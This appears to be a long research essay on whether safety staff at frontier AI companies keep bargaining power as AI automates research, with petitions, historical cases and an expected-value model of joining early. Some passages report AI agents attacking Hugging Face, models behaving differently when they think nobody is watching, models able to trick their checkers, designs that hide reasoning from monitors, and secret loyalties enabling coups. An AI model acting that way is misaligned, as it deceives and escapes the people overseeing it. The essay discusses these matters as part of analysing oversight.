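Formal authority seems to have mattered most at Thiokol. Hardy would have respected a refusal, so the outcome depended on four votes. If the engineers' agreement had also been required, the shuttle would probably not have launched that morning. In Chicago the objectors had nothing to withhold, because their part of the work was largely finished. AI safety staff have often been in a similar position, except where a company's rules require their approval.

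More time helped less than one might expect. The Chicago scientists had two months and changed nothing. The outcome depended on how many people had already committed themselves, publicly or privately, by the time someone objected. NASA had committed to a launch date before Thiokol's engineers took a position, and the managers on the call treated a delay as a change of plan that needed special justification.

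For AI companies, the most useful difference between these cases may be who had the burden of proof. Lund told the commission that Thiokol normally had to prove it was ready to fly, but that night had to prove it wasn't. Hardly anyone can prove in an evening that an accident will happen. The Chicago scientists had to show that a demonstration would work, while nobody had to show that bombing a city was necessary. On B-59, by contrast, doing nothing was safe, so someone who was merely unsure had good reason to say no.

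In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on Astra because it could not rule out a dangerous capability. Under a rule like that, an employee who objects only has to show that the evidence of safety is incomplete, not that a disaster will happen. A junior researcher with little standing can often do that. But Anthropic's old policy worked in much the same way, and Karnofsky felt that it pressured the people assessing its models to find them safe enough.

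## Whether staff keep their bargaining power as AI takes over the research

Unlike the Chicago scientists in 1945, employees of frontier AI companies can still withhold work that the companies need to build their next models. But if they wait until just before transformative AI to use this influence, AI may already be doing most of that work.

### Why companies listen to their researchers

Few people can do AI research well. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that competition to hire them in 2025 pushed pay for the most sought-after researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told her that chief executives have to prioritise safety and embrace regulation if they want to keep their best people.

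Researchers who leave often take their skills to a competitor, as Leike and Schulman did when they moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, thinks companies are scared that their staff will decide they work for "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire people. This fear gives safety staff some power. A company could probably replace many of them without delaying its next model, but it has to worry about how the people who build that model would react.

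Employees also know things that outsiders don't, but using this knowledge is risky. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, writes that companies tracing a leak check how often each employee opened the document, because someone agonising over whether to blow the whistle probably reads it many times. He also warns that people who complain internally and then go public are easy to identify. Anyone who has spent years building a reputation for frank objections will therefore be an obvious suspect.

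Researchers seem to have won some concessions in 2026. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some of them had openly criticised. Employees also say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation to backing a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a bill on independent audits in California. An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that the company ultimately bases its positions on what it sees in its own technology. Executives were also reacting to a political backlash against AI, so it is hard to tell how much influence the researchers had. These concessions were also about politics, and a company gives up much less by making them than by delaying a model.

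### The letter that brought Altman back

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, which had formal control of the company, dismissed Sam Altman. According to The Obsolete Newsletter, more than 700 of the 770 employees signed a letter demanding his return, and staff adopted the slogan "OpenAI is nothing without its people". The signers said they might follow Altman to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and he returned to OpenAI within days.

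This is the clearest case of staff overruling people with formal authority, but they used their power against the body that was supposed to restrain the company's leaders. Some people who worried about AGI also signed. Miles Brundage was among the earliest signers, and less than a year later he left OpenAI, writing that neither it nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI. At least one signer told the newsletter's author that they had changed their mind after learning more.

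The letter worked partly because the signers could all move to Microsoft, and because their demand was simple and shared by many of OpenAI's executives and investors. Staff would find it much harder to get 700 signatures, or job offers from Microsoft, for a demand that OpenAI delay its most valuable product.

By October 2024 OpenAI had grown to about 1,700 employees, so most of its staff had not been there when nearly everyone signed the letter.

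### The letter on military use

In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted permission to use AI models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing people without human oversight, and Anthropic refused. Employees at Google and OpenAI then signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their own companies to refuse too. Engadget counted more than 450 signatures at first, almost 400 of them from Google, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* later put the total at nearly 1,000.

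The Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" anyway, and OpenAI got the contract. The letter may still have made it easier for Anthropic to hold its position, and Curi reports that Anthropic's own researchers complicated its later attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon. So staff could make it hard for an employer to abandon a limit it had already announced, but they had less success getting a rival to adopt the same limit when a contract was on offer.

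### Pacing the Frontier

The petition *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) appeared a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Its signers warned that AI research done by AI could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing it down, but did not ask any company to slow down yet.

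On the evening of 28 July, Andrew Trask compared the signatures with the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, reproduces his count:

| Employer | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

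The Google headcount seems to cover only Google DeepMind, while the signatures include people from other parts of Google, so 1.9% is probably too high. A copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) made the same day also has 62 signatures from Meta, and 267 of its 1,134 signers are anonymous. Willison found 1,324 signatures by early August. Trask's total of 4% is about half of Jasmine Wang's later guess of 8 to 10%, partly because more people had signed by then and no doubt partly because the two counted employees differently. Both shares are far below that of the 2023 letter. Mowshowitz adds that a much larger share of the best-known researchers signed, and they are the hardest to replace.

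The list includes many of the people who disagree about whether to work at these companies. Nanda, Shah, Chughtai, Carlsmith, Hubinger and Coxon all signed. Nanda, who had declined to call publicly for a ban on AGI, wrote that ensuring an option to change pace was "obviously good". In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that many of the signers he had talked to did not want a pause. But Leo Gao of OpenAI signed because he thought that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". Nate Soares complained that the wording was too soft, and that "emerging risks" might make readers think of hacking incidents when many of the signers had human extinction in mind.

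Company leaders also signed the petition, including Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios. *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the petition, while Meta declined to comment. This support made the petition more influential in Washington, but it also makes the petition poor evidence that staff can make executives do something they don't want to do.

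Fortune (2026) suggests that employees' concerns were part of the reason OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training that summer. The break-ins probably mattered much more, since OpenAI had begun shutting down its research models before the petition appeared. President Trump later called the proposed slowdown a "HOAX". By November, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026), both companies were training stronger models and employees were complaining that executives were not listening. Anthropic announced its delay six days later but said nothing about giving in to staff. The petition's most useful effect may be that both companies have now publicly agreed they might need to slow down, which employees can quote back at them.

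### How automation could weaken staff

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes the most alarming argument about this. Seizing power illegally has always required help from many people, including soldiers, officials and engineers, who can stop the attempt if enough of them refuse. If AI systems can do these people's jobs, a leader no longer needs their consent. Davidson and his colleagues worry about AI systems loyal to a particular leader, secret loyalties built into a model during training, and a small group having sole access to the most powerful systems.

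The same reasoning applies to much less dramatic decisions. Suppose a chief executive wants to begin a training run that half the researchers consider unsafe. Today, their refusal to work on it might delay the company by months. If AI could write the code, run the experiments and fix the failures, their refusal might delay it by only a few days, and the chief executive would need only a handful of people with permission to start the run. The researchers would risk just as much by refusing but have much less effect.

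Secrecy could weaken staff further. Apollo Research's 2025 report *AI Behind Closed Doors* concerns companies that use their best systems internally without releasing them. Outsiders normally learn how capable AI has become when a company launches a model. If the company keeps the model and uses it to build the next one, progress could speed up greatly before outsiders noticed, and a small group could gain great power with few checks. Apollo proposed that safety frameworks cover internal use, and that companies set up internal oversight and tell selected outsiders, including governments, what they are doing.

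This has already begun to some extent. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that it did not plan to release "Model 2", a model apparently more powerful than Mythos (Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026)). It also raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". Outsiders know this only because Anthropic publishes Risk Reports.

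When fewer people know about a system, each has more valuable information but is also easier to identify. Other employees cannot refuse to work on something they have never heard of. The same problem arises with policy proposals. Anthropic privately circulated a draft federal bill under which the government could halt a training run only if the Commerce Secretary persuaded a single court in Washington that the danger was imminent. Wiblin objects that this secrecy made it very hard for anyone, inside or outside the company, to argue against the bill. After the text leaked and critics attacked it, Anthropic promised to rewrite part of it.

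The reported share of research done by AI has risen quickly. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its code. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company put the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" at 26% in August, up from under 1% in February.

These figures are not reliable enough to show how replaceable researchers have become. The companies measure themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. Writing code is only part of research, and people still supervise the work that Claude leads. Companies are also still hiring. OpenAI had about 1,700 employees in late 2024, and LinkedIn listed more than 10,000 in July 2026. The LinkedIn count may be inaccurate, and many of those people probably sell or support products, but a company would be unlikely to compete so fiercely for researchers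 it no longer needed. The rate of change is more worrying than the current level of automation. If Claude's share really rose that much in six months, researchers could lose much of their bargaining power faster than they could negotiate a new policy.

### Whether the last human checkers gain power

Staff could instead gain bargaining power for a while, because people who check or approve AI's work may become more valuable as AI produces more of it. Suppose 100 of a company's 1,000 researchers refuse to work. If AI does 26% of the research and people do the rest independently of one another, the company loses 7.4% of its output, less than the 10% it would have lost without AI. But suppose AI does nearly all the research, a person must check each result, and the checkers have no time to spare. The company then loses 10% of a much larger output. If AI has made the company ten times as productive,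 that loss equals the company's entire output before AI.

Market Business News' *Why training an AI replacement can create a dilemma for workers* describes a theoretical model in which the economists Joshua Gans and Peter Landry found a similar effect. In the model, a worker has to help train the AI that will replace them. Firing the worker would also end the training, so the threat of dismissal is weak, and the employer may have to offer more or accept slower progress. The employer can avoid this by credibly promising a bonus when the training is complete. Some safety staff would turn down such a bonus because they care more about the company being careful than about money, but the company may need help only from colleagues who would accept it.

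There is little evidence from real workplaces. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) mentions an MIT study of more than 20 companies that found employees were moving into supervisory roles. This fits the idea that people will do more checking, but supervisors don't necessarily have more influence over what the company does.

A checker's power also depends on the company caring about the check. A company in a race could drop the requirement, or let one AI model check another, before it was safe to do so. Checkers may also be unable to do the job properly. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher whom Wright quotes, warned in September that models are becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where they believe nobody is watching. Another researcher, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees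 alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models*, thought that models smarter than people would be able to trick them. A checker who can't evaluate a model can still refuse to certify it, but this matters little unless the company has to prove that the model is safe.

Staff might also be able to vouch for the company. Alexander points out that companies struggle to make believable promises because nobody inside can enforce them. He thinks a staff union, or a looser group with a friendlier name, could investigate and protest broken promises, which would give even employees who trust their leaders a reason to join. Executives who want to slow down only if their rivals do would benefit most, because they could point to staff at their own company and at rivals who would expose cheating.

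Alexander gives the example of a model design that makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor. OpenAI was investigating a leak about a design like this when it dismissed three researchers. If Altman argued that Anthropic would build it first, OpenAI's staff could ask Anthropic's staff whether they would strike to prevent that. If both groups refused to build it, neither company would have to fear that the other would get there first. US law protects two or more employees who act together over working conditions, even without a formal union, and Alexander thinks this could cover audits, whistleblowing and the automation of their own jobs. He concedes that the deal in his example might be on the edge of legality, and that Meta or DeepSeek could build the design anyway. The deal also works only while a strike would hurt the companies.

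### When influence would peak

Staff power may therefore rise early in automation, while AI makes each researcher more productive but still needs people to set directions and check results. It may then fall steeply once AI can do those jobs too, or once leaders decide to manage without the staff. Alexander expects that AI could start making researchers obsolete "as soon as next year", and 80,000 Hours has likewise warned company staff that their influence may soon disappear. If Shah is right that the acceleration will take years, staff have longer.

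This is a problem for the argument for waiting. The early decisions of crunch time, such as how much AI labour to devote to safety, would probably come while a walkout could still hurt the company. But the researchers' refusal would matter least when the company makes the choice that is hardest to undo, letting AI systems design their successors with hardly any human involvement. Staff who save their influence for that choice may do better to use it on the earlier decisions.

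Formal authority should last longer than bargaining power, because an officer whose signature the company requires has power even if they are easy to replace as a researcher. But leaders will find it easier to change that rule once they have no reason to fear how staff will react. Staff would therefore do well to use the threat of leaving, while they still have it, to get rules that outsiders can enforce. Alexander suggests demanding that the company set a date for giving independent evaluators employee-level access, and that it publish how it divides its compute and how fast its AI is improving itself. I would add a demand that a human sign off on each new model the company uses only internally, and that a regulator or outside evaluator be told whenever the company skips this step.

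Anthropic's staff may be approaching their strongest bargaining position. Its stock market listing in November should eventually let employees sell shares that they could rarely sell before, so leaving will cost them less. The listing also gives the company new shareholders to please, though Amodei wrote afterwards that it would not "bend to either business or political pressure". Researchers' pay is probably the best public sign of how long this will last. If companies stop bidding for researchers while models keep improving, the remaining staff's threats to leave will probably have lost much of their force.

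## How to weigh a future say against present costs

Before taking a job for the sake of a later decision, a person has to guess at several things, including how much their bargaining power will fade. Putting these guesses into a calculation helps show which ones matter most and how much the person can give up while waiting, though it doesn't make the guesses more reliable.

### A simple calculation

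The four conditions that an early hire must meet at a decisive moment all have to hold at once, so their chances multiply:

value of joining = (1 − q)^T × a × w × c × D − h × Y

- q is the attrition rate, the yearly chance that the person leaves, is dismissed or moves away from the decisions that matter, and T is the number of years until the decision.
- a is the chance of having authority or standing when the decision comes.
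- w is the chance of acting.
- c is the chance that acting changes the decision.
- D is the worth of the better decision, meaning how much better things would turn out, on average, if the company chose carefully.
- h is the holding cost for each year served, in the same units as D, and Y is the number of years the person can expect to serve.

Each chance assumes that the earlier conditions hold, so w is the chance that someone who has stayed for years and gained authority would act. That may be very different from the chance that a new recruit would act.

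### An example with invented numbers

Suppose, using invented numbers throughout, that the decision is three years away. An early hire has a 0.2 chance of having authority by then, a 0.5 chance of acting if they have it, and a 0.05 chance of changing the decision if they act. Multiplying these gives 0.005, so an early hire who was certain to stay would be worth 0.005 D, where D is the value of changing the decision. With 15% yearly attrition, the chance of still being there after three years is 0.85³, or 0.61, and the value falls to about 0.0031 D.

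The alternative is a late hire, whom the company recruits just before the decision. This person is certain to be there but has only a 0.05 chance of having authority. If the other chances are the same, a late hire is worth 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.00125 D, about 40% of the early hire's value before costs.

Both values are tiny fractions of D, but D may be enormous. If the better decision cut the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, the early hire would cut it by about three in 100,000, which is equivalent to saving roughly 250,000 people alive today. This is why some people take such small chances seriously. They have to take small harms from holding the job just as seriously, because slightly raising the chance of extinction does harm on the same scale.

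The early hire's only advantage is being four times as likely to have authority as a later hire. At about 37% attrition a year, the chance that the early hire is still there when the decisions are made falls to one in four, which cancels that advantage. Above that rate, hiring early is worse than hiring later, even if it has no downside in the meantime.

Below that rate, an early hire is still worth making if the holding cost is low enough. If attrition is 15% and people leave only at the end of a year, an early hire serves 1 + 0.85 + 0.72 = 2.57 years on average. The early hire's advantage over a late hire is 0.0018 D, so the break-even holding cost is 0.0018 D / 2.57, or about 0.0007 D a year.

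| Yearly attrition | Chance of still being there after three years | Value of early hire before costs | Average years served | Break-even yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.73 | 0.0036 D | 2.71 | 0.0009 D |
| 15% | 0.61 | 0.0031 D | 2.57 | 0.0007 D |
| 30% | 0.34 | 0.0017 D | 2.19 | 0.0002 D |
| 37% | 0.25 | 0.00125 D | 2.03 | 0 |

If yearly attrition doubles from 15% to 30%, the present sacrifice worth making for a future say falls by about 70%. Company-wide retention estimates imply yearly attrition of about 11% at Anthropic and 18% at OpenAI, but OpenAI's safety leaders have lost their posts at a much higher rate.

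Willingness to act matters just as much. If three years of keeping quiet reduced the early hire's chance of acting from 0.5 to 0.2, while a late hire's stayed at 0.5, the early hire would have no advantage. Anyone who takes Thomson's effectiveness trap seriously should worry about losing the willingness to act at least as much as about being dismissed.

The comparison also assumes that the person could get the job late. For someone with no realistic chance of that, the choice is between joining early and never joining, and the break-even cost rises to about 0.0012 D a year at 15% attrition.

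### What a year inside costs

The main downside of holding a job before the decision is usually that the employee helps the company build dangerous AI sooner. A crude estimate of this harm is the harm the company does in a year divided by its number of employees. At a company with 5,000 people, the average employee in the example would break even if the company's yearly harm were about 3.5 times the harm the better decision would prevent, assuming 15% attrition, or about 1.1 times at 30%. So if the better decision would cut the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, the company's ordinary work could add about 3.5 points a year at 15% attrition before the average employee should prefer to join later. Someone who thinks a company is more harmful than that probably shouldn't consider working there at all.

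However, some employees speed up transformative AI much more than others. 80,000 Hours thinks that training larger models on more data and computing power probably contributes most, while adapting finished models and building applications contributes less. Somebody who did ten times the average harm would break even at only 0.35 D a year for the whole company. Somebody who protects models from theft may do very little harm, and 80,000 Hours guesses that this work is useful no matter how responsible the company is.

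80,000 Hours isn't convinced by the argument that taking a job at an AI company does less harm because someone else would otherwise take it. A job offer is some evidence that the person would do the work better than the next candidate, and high salaries and fast hiring suggest that the companies are short of talent.

A better reason for lowering the estimate is that faster progress now may mean slower progress later. If companies hold back while the world's supply of computing power keeps growing, they may progress very quickly once they start using the surplus. But 80,000 Hours notes that OpenAI made a similar argument while Altman was pursuing large ventures to produce more computing power, which would add to the surplus.

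Someone who joins an AI company also gives up whatever they would have done elsewhere. For a safety researcher, this could be a job at a government institute, a university or a non-profit evaluator such as METR.

Some costs continue after the person leaves. Governments and independent evaluators may distrust a former employee, especially one who still owns shares. The person's opinions may also have moved towards those of their colleagues. 80,000 Hours thinks a complete reversal is unlikely, because the leading companies are at least somewhat concerned about the risks, but a smaller change could be enough to stop someone objecting. A person should count this change as either a holding cost or a lower chance of acting, because counting it as both would exaggerate its effect.

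### When the simple calculation is too pessimistic

The example leaves out the useful work many people do in the years before the decision. If that work does more good than the job's harm plus the value of the person's best alternative, the holding cost is negative. An early hire then beats a late one at any attrition rate up to 37%, and sometimes at higher rates. At 45% attrition, for example, the job would need to do only about 0.0002 D of net good a year to make up the difference. In that case, though, the person is mostly joining for the work, as Carlsmith did.

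People who leave can also do some good by warning the public, advising a government or taking their skills to a more careful company. The example assigns no value to this, although there is a 39% chance that the early hire has left by the third year. If the average departure were worth 0.001 D, the break-even cost at 15% attrition would rise from 0.0007 D to about 0.0009 D a year.

It also helps to learn things at the company that would be useful elsewhere. 80,000 Hours thinks that skills and connections can matter more than immediate impact for people early in their careers, because they have more years to use them. This reason is weaker if the decisive period begins in three years rather than 15.

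### When the decision comes sooner, or more than once

A shorter wait reduces both attrition and the total holding cost, but it leaves less time to gain authority. Suppose the decision is one year away and a new hire would have only a 0.1 chance of gaining authority by then. At 15% attrition, the break-even cost is about 0.0009 D a year, a little higher than for the three-year wait. With a five-year wait and the original 0.2 chance of authority, the break-even cost falls to about 0.0003 D a year. At 30% attrition, hiring late is better than a five-year wait even if the holding cost is zero. Someone joining now might well have to wait that long if Cotra's forecast of the early 2030s is right.

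The seven decisions that OpenAI and Anthropic made in 2026 suggest another change. Suppose the company makes three equally important decisions, one at the end of each year, and together they are worth D. The early hire's chance of having authority grows from 0.05 to 0.1 and then 0.2, and they are equally willing to act each time. At 15% attrition, the early hire is worth about 0.0020 D, while a late hire, who is there only for the last decision, is worth about 0.0004 D. The early hire is now worth nearly five times as much as the late one, up from two and a half times. But almost half of the early hire's value comes from the first two decisions, and is lost if they stay quiet until the third. If decisions come often, there is more reason to join early and to speak up without waiting.

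### Adding more insiders

Each further insider usually adds less. Suppose there is a 5% chance that one credible objection would change the decision. At 15% attrition, each early hire has a 6% chance of still being there, having authority and being willing to object. With ten such people, the chance that at least one will object is 47%. The 11th person adds only about half as much as the first did, and the 51st adds about 4% as much. These figures assume that their chances are independent, but colleagues who work for the same leaders often lose influence together, for instance in a reorganisation. Extra people may then add even less.

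This agrees with Shlegeris's advice about Anthropic. But sometimes one objection isn't enough. If leaders would back down only when 20 important researchers refused to work, the 20th would matter far more than the fifth. People hoping for a collective refusal should ask whether enough others would join them.

### When keeping an option open is worth paying for

Economists have a theory of when to delay a choice that is hard to undo. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) helped develop it for environmental decisions. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains it with a forest that people could keep or turn into farmland. They know what the crops would be worth, but they don't yet know whether the forest contains something precious, such as useful genetic information. If they keep the forest, they can still clear it later, but if they clear it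 now, they lose anything precious in it for good.

Keeping the forest therefore has an extra benefit, called quasi-option value, which is the gain from learning more before choosing. It requires uncertainty, a choice that is hard to reverse and an opportunity to learn. The OECD adds that people gain nothing by delaying if they cannot learn more.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied related ideas to business in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) works through one of their examples. A firm can spend 1,600 on a factory that will make one widget a year forever. A widget sells for 200 today, and next year the price will move permanently to either 100 or 300, with equal chances. The interest rate is 10%. On average, building now is worth 600, while waiting a year and building only if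 the price has risen is worth 773.

The firm gains from waiting only because it learns the price. If it put off building for a year without learning the price, the investment would be worth 545, about 55 less than if it built now. Learning adds about 227, so the net gain from waiting is 173.

Now suppose the firm might lose the right to build while it waits, as an employee might lose a job. With a 15% chance of this, waiting is worth 657 and still beats building now. With a 30% chance, waiting is worth only 541, so the firm should build now. The break-even chance is about 22%. Attrition is therefore a reason to use influence sooner, even when an employee would learn something by waiting.

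Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that the two theories were formally equivalent, though he later conceded that they give the same value only in special cases. He showed that choosing after learning is never worse on average than choosing beforehand, provided that learning is free. Formally, E[max(A, B)] is at least as large as max(E[A], E[B]), where A and B are the results of the two choices and E is the average over what might happen. He also pointed out that information is valuable only to someone who can still postpone the choice. An employee who learns that a model is dangerous after losing all influence over it gains much less than one who learns it earlier.

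*On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger 2014) distinguishes the two measures. Quasi-option value is the value of learning if people preserve the forest (227 in the widget example). Dixit and Pindyck's measure is the net value of holding back (173). According to the 2015 paper, quasi-option value stays above zero as long as any uncertainty remains, even when acting at once is clearly right and the net value of holding back is zero.

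This is a useful warning for employees who are saving their influence for later. They will nearly always learn something by waiting another month, whether from a new test or a new executive. If they consider only what they might learn, and not what they lose by waiting, they will never speak.

### Joining, speaking and leaving

*Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment* found that a firm has less reason to invest now if it can expand later, and more reason if it can later sell some of what it buys. By analogy, someone has less reason to join an AI company now if they could join later, and more reason if they could easily leave.

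Suppose that half of the jobs in the example would lead to a 0.38 chance of authority and half to a 0.02 chance, which still averages 0.2, and that people can tell which kind they have only after a year. If those with the worse jobs then leave, the break-even cost at 15% attrition rises from 0.0007 D to about 0.0009 D a year. This benefit depends on their actually leaving, which is easier with precautions like Carlsmith's.

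Ordinary objections are seldom irreversible, so option theory gives little reason to hold them back. It gives a stronger reason to delay resigning or going to the press, since the person probably can't return. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, found that under reasonable assumptions a firm should wait to make an irreversible investment until the benefits are twice the costs. They applied the same analysis to scrapping a project. The ratio may be different for a resignation, but an employee shouldn't necessarily quit as soon as the job looks slightly harmful.

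Waiting can also allow permanent harm. The OECD discusses this problem in climate policy, where a government that delays may avoid wasting money it can't recover but lets the planet warm. An employee who delays a resignation keeps their access, but in the meantime the company may release a model's weights or let an AI system design its successor. When the harm is at least as hard to undo as the resignation, the employee has much less reason to wait.

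The calculation also changes as the decision gets closer. At the start, a person faces up to three years of costs for a value of 0.0031 D. After two years, if they still have a 0.2 chance of authority, they face only one more year of costs for a value of 0.0043 D. So a person may be right to stay in a job that they would have been wrong to take. But if the expected date keeps moving, someone who believes every year that the decision is one year away can keep deciding to stay, and end up bearing far greater costs than they would have accepted at the start.

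People can easily spend too much effort on these refinements. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which quasi-option value justified preserving more forest but mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth. This is limited evidence, and it may not apply to AI companies, but a person will probably gain more from better estimating how harmful their job is than from refining their theory of when to quit.

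### Influence can make decisions worse

Safety staff can be wrong, so when they change a company's decision they may make it worse. In an online debate about whether Anthropic deserves trust, one commenter argued that AI safety people often have strong and somewhat arbitrary opinions about what a company must never do, and that it has sometimes been good that staff did not press Anthropic's leaders harder. The commenter's main example was the company's decision to build frontier models, which many safety-minded people opposed but the commenter thought was probably good for the world.

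The same commenter, however, thought Anthropic's leaders had been either dishonest or negligently bad at predicting whether they would push the frontier, and worried much less about misalignment than they should. If the evidence of danger were ambiguous, the leaders might go ahead with stronger models when the commenter would not. Staff pressure could therefore be harmful on one decision and badly needed on another.

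The commenter also doubted that most safety staff had time, alongside their jobs, to judge their leaders well. It would take a lot of work to become confident that the company was behaving badly on, say, a state bill. The commenter suggested leaving that judgement to somebody with less of a conflict of interest, who could do the work once for many employees. Another participant replied that people in the field have a voice and much of the relevant context, so they have a duty to find out whether their company is doing serious harm, and to object if its leaders lobby against regulation.

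The reply is persuasive about the duty but doesn't solve the problem of time. Employees could address both by agreeing on an outsider they trust to study the company's conduct and then acting on what that person finds.

The calculation can allow for mistakes. Suppose an insider who changes a decision improves it 70% of the time and makes it worse by the same amount 30% of the time. The expected value of their influence is then 40% of what it would be if they always improved the decision, and the break-even cost at 15% attrition falls from 0.0007 D to about 0.0003 D a year. If they were equally likely to improve or worsen the decision, the expected value would be zero.

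Early hires may also become worse judges while they wait. If an early hire improves 60% of the decisions they change and a late hire 70%, the early hire is worth about 0.0006 D and the late hire 0.0005 D, so even a small holding cost would cancel the advantage. But early hires may judge better because they know more about the company. It's hard to say which effect is usually larger.

If an unnecessary delay does only a tenth of the harm that a necessary delay prevents, someone who asks for delay does more good than harm on average, even if they are right only 30% of the time. Many safety staff seem to assume something like this. But it is less true in a close race, where an unnecessary delay may let a less careful company take the lead, and it doesn't apply to staff who use their influence to speed things up.

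### What to estimate for a particular job

A person considering a particular job can replace the invented numbers with their own. The most important things to find out are:

- When the decision is likely to come, and whether there will be one or many. If there will be many, the person should ask what a newcomer could do about the next one.
- How many of the safety staff who worked there three years ago still take part in decisions about releases.
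- Who has authority over those decisions, how long they took to get it, and whether the company has hired outsiders into similar posts. If it often does, joining early has less of an advantage.
- Whether leaders have ever changed a costly decision because an employee objected. 80,000 Hours recommends looking at what a company spends and which deals it signs, because its employees, though mostly honest, tend to be people who already believe in its decisions.
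- How many people inside would make the same objection anyway.
- What the work would speed up, and what the person would otherwise do. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging applicants for risk-reducing jobs to try for other roles, so it is worth checking this again whenever the job changes.
- How the person has behaved before. Someone who has never objected to an employer's decision should not assume a 50% chance of doing so when the stakes are highest.
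- How often the person's past judgements about AI turned out to be right, and who outside the company would tell them if their judgement was getting worse.
- What leaving would cost and what it would achieve, including any shares the person would lose and any limits on what they could say afterwards.
- How high the holding cost could go before they would leave. They should work this out before joining and revisit it each year, counting only the years still to come and noting whether the expected date of the decision has moved.
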